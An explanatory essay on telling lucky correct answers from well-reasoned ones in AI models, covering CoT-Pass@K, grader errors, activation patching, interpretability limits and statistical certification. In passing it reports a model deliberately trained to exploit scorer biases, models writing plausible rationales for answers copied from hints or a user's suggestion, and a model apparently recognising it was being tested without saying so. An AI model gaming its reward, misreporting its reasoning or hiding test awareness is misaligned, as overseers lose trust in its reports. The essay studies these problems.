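Researchers often let a model try a problem K times and count it as solved if at least one attempt gives the right answer. This measure, called Pass@K, increasingly rewards luck as K grows. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

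Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is also accurate and complete. Suppose a model makes G attempts, of which C have the right answer and D have both the right answer and correct reasoning. If W(n) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n, then

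Pass@K = 1 − W(G − C) / W(G)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − W(G − D) / W(G)

The fraction in each formula is the chance that all K attempts, drawn at random from the G, are failures.

For example, suppose two models each make ten attempts at a problem, and K is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten. Model A gets four right answers, but only one has correct reasoning. There are 20 ways to choose three of its six wrong answers, so its Pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. Nine of its attempts lack either a right answer or correct reasoning, and there are 84 ways to choose three of those, so its CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%. Model B gets three right answers, all with correct reasoning, so both its scores are 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Model A therefore scores higher than Model B on Pass@3 but much lower on CoT-Pass@3.

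Wen and colleagues used the measure in a dispute over whether training that rewards correct final answers adds new ability. Some researchers had concluded that it doesn't, because although a trained model is more likely to succeed on a single attempt, the untrained model often catches up when both get many attempts. Wen's team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained this way. The untrained model caught up on Pass@K, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every K up to 1,024. Many of the untrained model's extra successes were right answers with bad reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set that included a lot of physics.

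The reward in this training depends only on the answer, yet the reasoning improves too. Wen and colleagues explain this by assuming that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, if 20% of attempts have correct reasoning and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time, the average success rate is 42%. Training strengthens whatever does better than average, so on balance it favours correct reasoning. But a right answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is correct or flawed, and in this example 24 of every 42 right answers come from flawed reasoning. When the team repeated the training themselves, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

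### Actions that work and explanations that don't

Outside mathematics, a grader can check an explanation against what happens next. Camilo Chacón Sartori did this in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model. In each round, the model was given some measurements, gave a diagnosis, chose a change and was shown the result.

In one task, the model adjusted a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, to make small programs run faster. The measurements gave only indirect clues about what the processor was doing. In the other task, the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier, and the measurements showed directly how the training was going. An action counted as a success if it improved the result, and an explanation did if the measurement it named changed as the model had predicted.

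| | Successful actions | Successful explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The difference changes by 61 points between the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. In one compiler case, the model's explanation was that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the other task, the model's diagnosis that a new training method had made learning unstable was correct, but its remedy did not work, and the error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

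These rates only set limits on how many successful actions had a wrong explanation. If they cover the same rounds, between 31% and 59% of all compiler rounds combined a successful action with a wrong explanation, or between 43% and 82% of the successful actions. For the training settings, the same calculation gives between 0% and 17%.

Chacón Sartori reads the compiler result as epistemic luck, with actions that were, in Sosa's terms, accurate but not apt. But he also suggests that the actions succeeded because the model had absorbed decades of good advice about compilers, and following good advice is not luck. To show that the result was luck, we would need to know how often a randomly chosen setting speeds up these programs. The 72% may also depend heavily on the set-up, since the model's average success rate peaked at 33% in a separate compiler test that varied how many past rounds it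 could see.

The explanation measure also has an uncertainty that Chacón Sartori puts at 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can change for unrelated reasons and a true explanation can concern something nobody measured. The second problem matters most for the compiler, where much of the processor's activity is hidden. The tasks also differ in how many changes are available and how well established the advice is, so the experiment does not show that visibility caused the swing.

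### Errors by the graders

Most large audits use language models as graders, because experts cannot read thousands of solutions. Petrov and colleagues tested three models this way, giving each the marking scheme and a correct solution. Human graders had given o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. The newer o4-mini was closer to the human grades, but it favoured answers from models made by OpenAI, its developer.

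Newer graders are better, but some more than others. On the 2026 olympiad, GPT-5.4's grades nearly matched the final ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, compared with 47% after human review.

A grader can also be too harsh, and even a modest number of false alarms can inflate the reported rate of flawed reasoning. Suppose that 10 of 100 correct answers have flawed reasoning. A grader that catches nine of them but also flags 20% of the 90 sound ones will report 27 flawed answers, nearly three times the true number. Sheng and colleagues checked their judges against people on a set of practice solutions. The judges for example values, missing steps and rounding agreed with people in 91% to 96% of cases, but the judge for calculations agreed in only 71%. Because a solution fails if any judge flags it, the false alarms of all the judges add up.

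Advani measured agreement among the three graders on 500 steps and found a score of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues had a small model check each chain of thought several times. They compared three rules for accepting a chain, which required one check, a majority of checks, or every check to pass. The trained model still scored highly when every check had to pass. Repeating the check reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

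Knowing the right answer seems to give models little help in finding faulty reasoning steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find such steps. Without the answer, the models judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly and identified the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Giving them the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

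Models are also inconsistent when they judge their own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to give a right answer with a deliberately wrong rationale, and then to judge what it had written. Agreement between the two roles averaged 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no judgement, that means agreeing 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00, while the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance. When the rationale was meant to be incomplete instead of wrong, average agreement was −0.08. This is worrying for audits, because missing steps were the most common flaw in the inequality solutions.

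A model may score low because it failed to write a wrong rationale, not because it judged badly. A model can also score high and still be unreliable. In a comparison using medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more often tended to repeat more of the mistakes that physicians had identified.

### Wrong steps that the answer did not need

Even a perfect grader can judge only the written steps, which may not be how the model reached its answer. In the triangle example from Barez and colleagues, the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 cm but then uses 13 cm to calculate the perimeter. If the two shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm, it gets the correct answer of 30 cm, whereas using 16 cm would have given 33 cm.

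The written solution contains a serious error, and a grader is right to mark it, but the error did not produce the answer. The model must have got 13 some other way, perhaps from a correct calculation it never wrote down, or from memory, since 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a well-known textbook triangle. On Advani's scale, the verdict would depend on how many steps the working is divided into. If the solution has six steps and only one is wrong, it scores 0.83 and passes, but the same working divided into four steps would score 0.75 and fail.

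Advani's opening example has the same problem. A model works out 15% of 80 by writing "80 × 0.2 = 12". The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15. A model that had actually multiplied by 0.2 would have got 16, so this one probably reached the right answer another way and wrote down the wrong multiplier.

Graders can partly allow for this. Conmy and colleagues gave their automated grader a list of questions about each suspect step, including whether the valid steps would lead to the same answer on their own and whether the model later admitted the mistake. These questions help separate a harmless slip from an error that the written argument needs. They cover only the written argument, though, and finding out whether the model used a step takes an experiment, such as the edits described in the previous section.

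A flawless derivation is no easier to interpret, because the model may not have used it to reach the answer. A model that remembers the perimeter of the 5-12-13 triangle could settle on 30 cm before writing anything, then write a perfect calculation with Pythagoras's theorem. The grader would give every step full marks whether or not the model had used any of them. Models in the hint experiments wrote plausible arguments for answers they had taken from the prompt, and a good argument is even easier to write when the answer is true.

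## Experiments that change what happens inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model used its written calculation or remembered the answer by changing some of its activations while it runs and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### Replacing "Texas" with "California"

The basic technique, activation patching, compares two questions that ought to involve the same kind of middle step. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A tester can find out whether a model does the same in four steps:

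1. Ask the model about Dallas and save its activations. It answers Austin.
2. Ask the same question about Oakland, which is in California, and save those activations too. It answers Sacramento.
3. Ask about Dallas again, but at one chosen place inside the model, overwrite the activations with those from the Oakland run.
4. See what the model answers now.

If the chosen place holds the state and the answer depends on it, the model should output Sacramento, even though the question still mentions Dallas. If it still outputs Austin, either the state is held somewhere else or the answer doesn't depend on it.

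In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most contribute to several unrelated functions. The team therefore trained a second network to approximate the model's activations with 30 million "features", which are inactive most of the time and often correspond to one recognisable concept. They turned down the features for Texas and turned up the features for California, instead of copying everything from the Oakland run. After this change, the model answered Sacramento.

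Changing Dallas to Oakland in the question could not have shown this. A model that had memorised a list pairing cities with their state capitals would also answer Sacramento, without representing any state. Such a model would have no representation of Texas for the patch to replace.

Patching is therefore a sensitivity test on a middle step. If m is the model's answer after the patch, the tester measures

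P(m = the answer that the new middle value implies | the middle value has changed).

This is stricter than asking whether the answer changes, because a patch that merely damages the model could turn "Austin" into nonsense.

A new question can also make the model switch from recalling an answer to calculating one, whereas patching keeps the old question and changes how the model processes it.

Replacing Texas tests only the second half of the route, from the state to its capital. To test the first half, Lindsey's team turned down the features for Dallas. The features for Texas became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the team instead turned down the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. Both results are what we would expect if the model used the two-step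 route.

Some features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" without going through Texas. The swap shows that the two-step route can override this shortcut when the California features are strong enough, but it doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer.

### Scoring a whole algorithm

One successful swap is weak evidence that a model follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, uses many swaps to test a complete algorithm. The tester writes down the steps that the model is supposed to follow and matches each variable in those steps to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of those parts always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching variable. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange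 intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a tester asks for the capital and, in a separate question, the largest city of the state containing Dallas, then does the same for Oakland and Buffalo. The right answers are Austin and Houston for Texas, Sacramento and Los Angeles for California, and Albany and New York City for New York. The proposed algorithm finds the state first and then looks up its capital or largest city. For each of the six questions, the tester can copy in a value from any of the four questions about other states, which makes 24 swaps. In half of them, both questions ask for a capital or both ask for a largest city.

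| What the copied part of the network holds | Correct swaps, same kind of question | Correct swaps, different kind | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| The final answer | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 50% |
| Nothing that the answer depends on | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0% |

Using different kinds of question distinguishes the first two rows. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the tester replaces one part's value with its value from a question about the largest city in the state containing Oakland. The algorithm predicts that the model will answer Sacramento. It will if the part holds the state, but if the part holds the final answer, the model will answer Los Angeles. A tester who used only questions about capitals would score both parts at 100% and could easily mistake the part that holds the answer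 for one that holds the state.

Real results are usually less clear-cut. If a shortcut such as the one from Dallas to Austin overrode six of the 24 swaps, accuracy would be 75%. The model might then follow the algorithm for some cities and not for others, or it might follow a different algorithm that happens to give the same answer three times out of four. Only checking which swaps failed can help distinguish these two possibilities.

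### Two diagnoses and a cosine

The same methods can show whether a sensible medical answer came from a sensible diagnosis. Lindsey's team described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active even though the question never mentioned it. When the team suppressed those features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders had also been active from the start, so the model had switched to its other candidate diagnosis.

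In another case, it was less clear whether the model had a good reason for proposing a good question. A 45-year-old man had been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles were swollen. The model proposed asking about chest pain, which helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. But the features for such a blockage received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Even with a detailed map of the features behind the question, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two conditions against each other or was influenced by the fact that one of them is immediately life-threatening.

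In the clearest example of an accident, a user asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 as part of a calculation, and said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly, and instead worked backwards from the user's answer. Features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Turning down the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

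The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. But the model got 0.8 from the user's suggested answer of 4, and the same method would have given 0.6 if the user had suggested 3. When the team varied the suggestion, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the user's answer. In another version, which used the square root of 0.64, a value the model can calculate, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right final answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

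The researchers could have discovered that the model depended on the user's suggestion just by varying it. Looking inside the model also showed how the dependence worked, and in particular that the model had chosen the intermediate figure to fit the conclusion. However, the researchers knew where to look because they had written the suggestion themselves, and they acknowledge that an influence nobody suspects would be harder to find. Their method also could not explain why the model paid attention to the suggestion.

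### Sums solved by partial rules

It is harder to say whether the model's ordinary arithmetic relies on a wrong reason. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, and includes a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, matching a 6 and a 9 to a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

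That explanation is wrong, but the method works whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the true sum is then the one nearest the estimate. An estimate of 92 is closest to 95, but an estimate of 89 would have been closest to 85, making the answer wrong by ten. A tester could look for this weakness by checking whether the model's errors tend to be multiples of ten.

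In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar in several earlier models. Many neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the likelihood of answers consistent with it. No single neuron solved the sum, and the models followed no step-by-step algorithm. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

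A partial rule can still be a right reason for an answer. For example, 95 is the right answer partly because 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The space above a patient's shoulders, by contrast, is no part of what makes a diagnosis right. Together, the rules need to determine the answers to the sums that people will ask about. Rules that cover two-digit numbers perfectly may leave gaps among six-digit ones, and a correct answer near such a gap would be fragile even if every rule behind it were true.

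The model also uses the rule for 6 and 9 outside written sums. Lindsey's team found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement that started at minute 6 would end. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at minute 45. The feature was also active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Memorising the answer to 36 + 59 would not explain why the model uses the same feature for a journal citation.

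Separate rules can also produce a right answer without the middle step a person would expect. One prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked the model to put the initials together. The model used a separate rule to find each letter, and no feature for the whole word became active until after the model had written it. The model usually spelled the word correctly, but it had roughly a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH", a mistake that a person who had understood the word would be unlikely to make.

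### Predicting faulty steps

Zheng Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program can learn to tell sound reasoning steps from unsound ones by the traces they leave inside a model. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they mapped which features had influenced which others for each step that a model wrote, and trained a classifier to predict from the shape of the map whether the step was correct. The classifier predicted this better than methods that used only the model's outputs or its raw activations. In one arithmetic problem, the maps showed that a multiplication feature had become active too early. Suppressing it corrected the mistake, which suggests that the classifier had detected a cause of the error and not only a sign of it.

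The signs of error differed considerably between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on one kind may not work on another. A bigger limitation for detecting luck is that the classifier learns from steps labelled correct or incorrect. A step that reaches the right number by a bad method is labelled "correct", so the classifier learns to accept it. To catch such steps, somebody would have to label the methods, because no answer key contains those labels.

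### Explanations that fit too easily

Every experiment of this kind depends on mapping parts of a network to meaningful quantities such as "the state", and a flexible enough mapping can make almost anything fit. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also tested language models whose weights were still random. These models could not work out which of two people a sentence refers to, but with a flexible enough mapping they still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on that task.

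The memorised list of cities shows how this can happen. Suppose the network stores only the city and looks up the capital directly. A complicated mapping can include its own table of which city is in which state, which it uses to translate "Dallas" into "Texas". To change the state to California, the experimenter uses the mapping to replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", and the network looks up Sacramento. The experiment succeeds even though the network never stores the state, because the mapping contains that information.

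Testers can rule out many spurious matches by allowing only simple mappings, such as a single direction in the activations for each concept. But this assumes that models store concepts in a simple form, and a model that stored the state in a complicated way would fail the test unfairly. Testers can also fit the mapping on some cities and test it on others, since a memorised table will not contain El Paso if the tester did not use it for fitting. Lindsey's experiments have further protection because the team trained the features to reproduce activations in general, not to make the Dallas experiment work, and chose the labels and groupings before measuring the effects of changing the features.

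Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common ways of explaining AI models, including some causal ones, also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

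One such test is to compare the change with a random one. Wang and colleagues removed the concepts shared by a model's direct answer and its written reasoning, and the answer's probability fell. Removing equal numbers of other concepts, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the fall was not merely the result of disturbing the model. However, this does not prove that the team had labelled the shared concepts correctly.

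Even an honest analysis of a trained network may leave several explanations that fit the evidence. Budding gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers might fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, or the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. Showing the network a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would test which rule fits, but would still only give evidence about its behaviour. Patching the part that responds to ears can give better evidence of what causes the answers. But several ways of dividing the network into parts may all predict the effects of every patch tried so far.

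This is a serious problem for detecting accidents only when the surviving explanations disagree about whether the answer depended on the right evidence. If they all attribute a Covid diagnosis to the lungs, a doctor doesn't need to know which one is right. If one attributes it to the lungs and another to the hospital's label in the corner of the image, the tester should look for a patch for which the two predict different results.

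### Backup routes and unnatural states

Disabling the component that produced a model's answer does not always change the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, and found that another layer would compensate. A tester who removes a component and sees the same answer may therefore wrongly conclude that the component played no part in the original answer.

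This can hide an accident. Suppose a model copies its answer from a hint but could also solve the problem itself. If the tester removes the features for the hint, the model solves the problem and gives the same correct answer, so the hint appears to have played no part. Replacing the hinted answer with a different one is a better test, because a model that was copying will now give the new answer. Similarly, swapping Texas for California is better evidence than removing Texas would have been, because the model could still have answered Austin through the direct route from Dallas.

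A weak route can also decide the answer. Anthropic deliberately trained one model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers, including a supposed bias toward chocolate in recipes. Asked in one word for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model replied "Chocolate". Most of the influence on that answer came from a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up, and only a little came from features that represented the scorers' biases. Yet when Lindsey's team pushed those weaker features in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables". This can happen when an answer is close to changing, so the effect of a patch doesn't measure the share of the answer that a component produced.

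A patch may also fail because it was applied in the wrong place. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often selects the last word of the second line before starting that line. Changing features at the line break could replace the planned word "rabbit", but the same change at any other word had no effect. The layer matters too. Wang and colleagues found that removing concepts generally had the largest effect in the middle and later layers. The effect was spread over most layers in Qwen3 models but concentrated in a few in Llama-3.1-8B. Testing a single layer could therefore make two models look different when they differ only in which layers do the computation.

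Another objection is that patching creates states the model never reaches by itself, so the resulting answer might reveal more about how the model fails in unusual states than about how it normally works. No ordinary question makes a model process the word "Dallas" and the state California as if they belonged together. Lindsey's team also set some features well outside their normal range, for instance to a negative multiple of their usual value. When they replaced Texas with places that are not American states, they sometimes had to intervene more strongly before the answer changed, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into that part of the model's processing.

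A state that could not occur in ordinary use can still be informative, just as a mechanic can learn what a cable does by disconnecting it. But the later parts of the model must respond to the new value as they do in normal runs. It is a good sign if a moderate change moves the answer to Sacramento specifically and the rest of the model's output remains sensible. It is a bad sign if only an extreme change works, or if many unrelated changes have the same result.

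Patching a model's activations shows what its answer depended on. But a patched case is no evidence about safety, because no user will ever edit the activations. A tester has to find out separately how often that dependence leads to errors in realistic cases.

### When a change counts as an intervention

All these experiments assume that the tester changed the state and nothing else. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines what justifies this assumption. On the natural view, an action counts as an intervention on a quantity only if it changes that quantity as the causal model specifies and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In a medical trial, for example, an intervention on the treatment should change who gets the drug but not how the drug affects a patient. Other quantities may change, but only as effects of the intervention.

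They use an invented dialogue to show that this requirement can become circular. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which tend to rise and fall together. Sofia is certain that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again without disturbing A. He eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, and Sofia declares that she was right.

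Somebody who believed that B causes A could not have used the experiment to refute her, because she predicted that A would stay the same and would accept an action as a proper intervention on B only if A did. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading of "intervention", every causal model that fits the original observations passes every possible test. They also prove that no reading can avoid this circularity while satisfying four intuitive requirements, so a researcher who wants a model to be refutable has to give up at least one of them. They then examine five readings that do allow a model to fail.

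Unlike Omar, a tester who patches a language model knows exactly which numbers changed. But the tester can't be sure that changing those numbers amounts to changing the state from Texas to California. Suppose the patched model answers "Los Angeles" instead of "Sacramento". The tester could conclude that the model doesn't work out the state first. Or they could decide that the patch also disturbed the part that registers the question about a capital, discard the result and try another patch. If they discard every patch that fails to produce "Sacramento", the two-step explanation will eventually pass the test whatever the model does.

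The remedy is to decide what makes a patch acceptable without looking at the answer it produces. A tester could require that the features for naming a capital keep at least 90% of their normal strength, and count every patch that meets this standard, including those that give the wrong city. Some apparent successes also need careful interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues note that, because of how they hold activations fixed during a patch, some of its effects on features inside the model agree with their map by construction. They therefore treat the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence.

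### From complete explanations to partial readings

A more practical problem is that these methods often fail to give a clear result. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The second network reproduces the original imperfectly, and the maps do not show how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. If a tester investigates 100 correct answers and gets a clear result for 25, the tester still doesn't know whether any of the other 75 were accidents. The 25 are also not a random sample, because simple routes are easier to trace.

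*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult. One reason for urgency, according to the update, is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) explained a similar, earlier change at Google DeepMind, whose team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

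*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. It claims that most individual neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters, so nobody needs a second network to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it would remove one source of error, the mismatch between the model and the second network's approximation of it. Testers would still have to find out which neurons a particular answer depended on.

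Lindsey describes translating activations into text as more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. The idea is that the second copy can rebuild the activation only if the description contains what was in it.

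Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used such descriptions to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They confirmed these findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions. A description could include a false detail without making the reconstruction less accurate.

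Simpler tools detect single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens", a fixed calculation for each layer that turns activations into a list of words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, but they call the result preliminary. For the question about Dallas, a good lens would show "Texas" at some point between the question and the answer.

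Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also can't show on their own whether an answer was an accident. Finding "Texas" among a model's activations shows that the model represented the state, but the answer could still have come from the direct link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, the tester has to replace Texas with another state inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match. The copy that turns descriptions back into activations might make this easier, since a tester could replace "Texas" with "California" in the description, convert it back and insert the result into the model.

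## What could certify that a correct answer is no accident

Replacing Texas with California inside a model can show that one answer depended on the right state. This makes the model's answers about other cities more credible, but it guarantees nothing about them. A certificate is a guarantee, with stated assumptions, that covers cases nobody has tested. For example, a tester might certify that a model errs on fewer than one in a hundred questions of a certain kind, or that changing any single word of a question won't change the answer. A certificate can fail because an assumption is false. Even if it holds, it may have little to do with whether the answer is connected to what makes it right.

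### Bounds from random samples

The simplest certificate comes from counting. Suppose a tester draws 300 variants at random from a neighbourhood N, independently of one another, and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate on N were 1%, it would have only a 4.9% chance of doing so, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n passes and no failures, the upper bound is

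1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Variants passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out the general method in 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided form, which is slightly stricter and gives a bound of 1.2% after 300 passes.

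Test variants can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the tester writes 30 wordings and fills each with ten sets of numbers. If the model's failures depend mainly on the wording, these 300 variants provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones would, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

A model can also have a low failure rate with zero sensitivity. If only one variant in 1,000 changes the right answer, a model that always gives the original answer will pass 300 random tests in a row 74% of the time. The resulting 1% bound on its failure rate is true, because the model fails only 0.1% of the time. To certify sensitivity, the tester has to sample answer-changing variants and count them separately. If 60 of the 300 variants change the right answer and the model passes them all, its failure rate on them is below 4.9%, so its sensitivity is at least 95%.

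*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) certifies language models by sampling questions from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The method was first called QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C. A program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a multiple-choice question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. The prompt includes passages about the things on the path, and in a harder version the program shuffles these passages and adds distracting ones. Each certificate uses 250 random prompts and gives a 95% interval for the model's chance of answering correctly.

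On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o's average interval was 80% to 89% without distractions and 62% to 74% with them. On medical questions, it was 97% to 100% without distractions and 85% to 95% with them. Even a model that answered all 250 prompts correctly could be certified for at most 98.5%.

Because each prompt has its own right answer, these certificates concern global safety. They don't show where the answers came from. A model that had learned about the drug in training could earn the same certificate without using the passages. To rule this out, a tester would have to alter the passages so that they supported a different answer, and certify the model on those prompts.

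In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, the published version of this work, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) object that fixed test sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A certificate also covers prompts that nobody drew, but only those that the program could have drawn. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a programming language for specifying distributions of prompts and drawing independent samples from them. In one application, they certified with high confidence that the vision model Qwen-VL responds safely at most 10% of the time when a car has to turn right in the rain. They call statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for models in real use, because methods that analyse a model's weights don't scale to large models and need access that most developers don't give.

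A bound on errors can fail badly when the questions change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence meets a threshold, which is meant to keep errors among the accepted answers below 20%. The researchers set the threshold on school science questions and then applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, and nearly half of the answers accepted from Llama 3.1 8B were wrong.

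Even on the right distribution, a bound on the failure rate limits only the average across questions. Vandenburgh distinguishes justification, which requires error to be unlikely overall, from knowledge, which requires each individual judgement to be robust. A failure rate below 1% meets the first requirement, and a reliabilist may ask for no more. But the model could still fail every time on a particular set of questions that makes up one in 200 of the total, and the user's question may be in that set.

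Proving that a model can fail is easier than proving that it can't. Nazeri's team studied the chance that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Their algorithm searches for harmful continuations and adds up the model's probabilities of writing them. If it finds three with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the model produces a harmful response at least 0.4% of the time. This minimum is certain, so it needs no confidence level, and the same method would give a minimum rate of wrong answers. Adding up the probabilities of right answers would give an upper bound on the failure rate. That is practical for a one-word answer, but when the answer follows a long chain of thought, the texts that anyone could list make up a tiny share of the total probability.

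### Guarantees for a region of inputs

Sampling can miss rare failures. A different kind of certificate covers every input in a region, including any an attacker might choose. The most scalable method is randomized smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues and then Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019. It makes many noisy copies of an image, has the model classify each one, and takes a majority vote. A slightly different image would produce nearly the same noisy copies, so it could shift the vote only slightly. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the image can overturn it.

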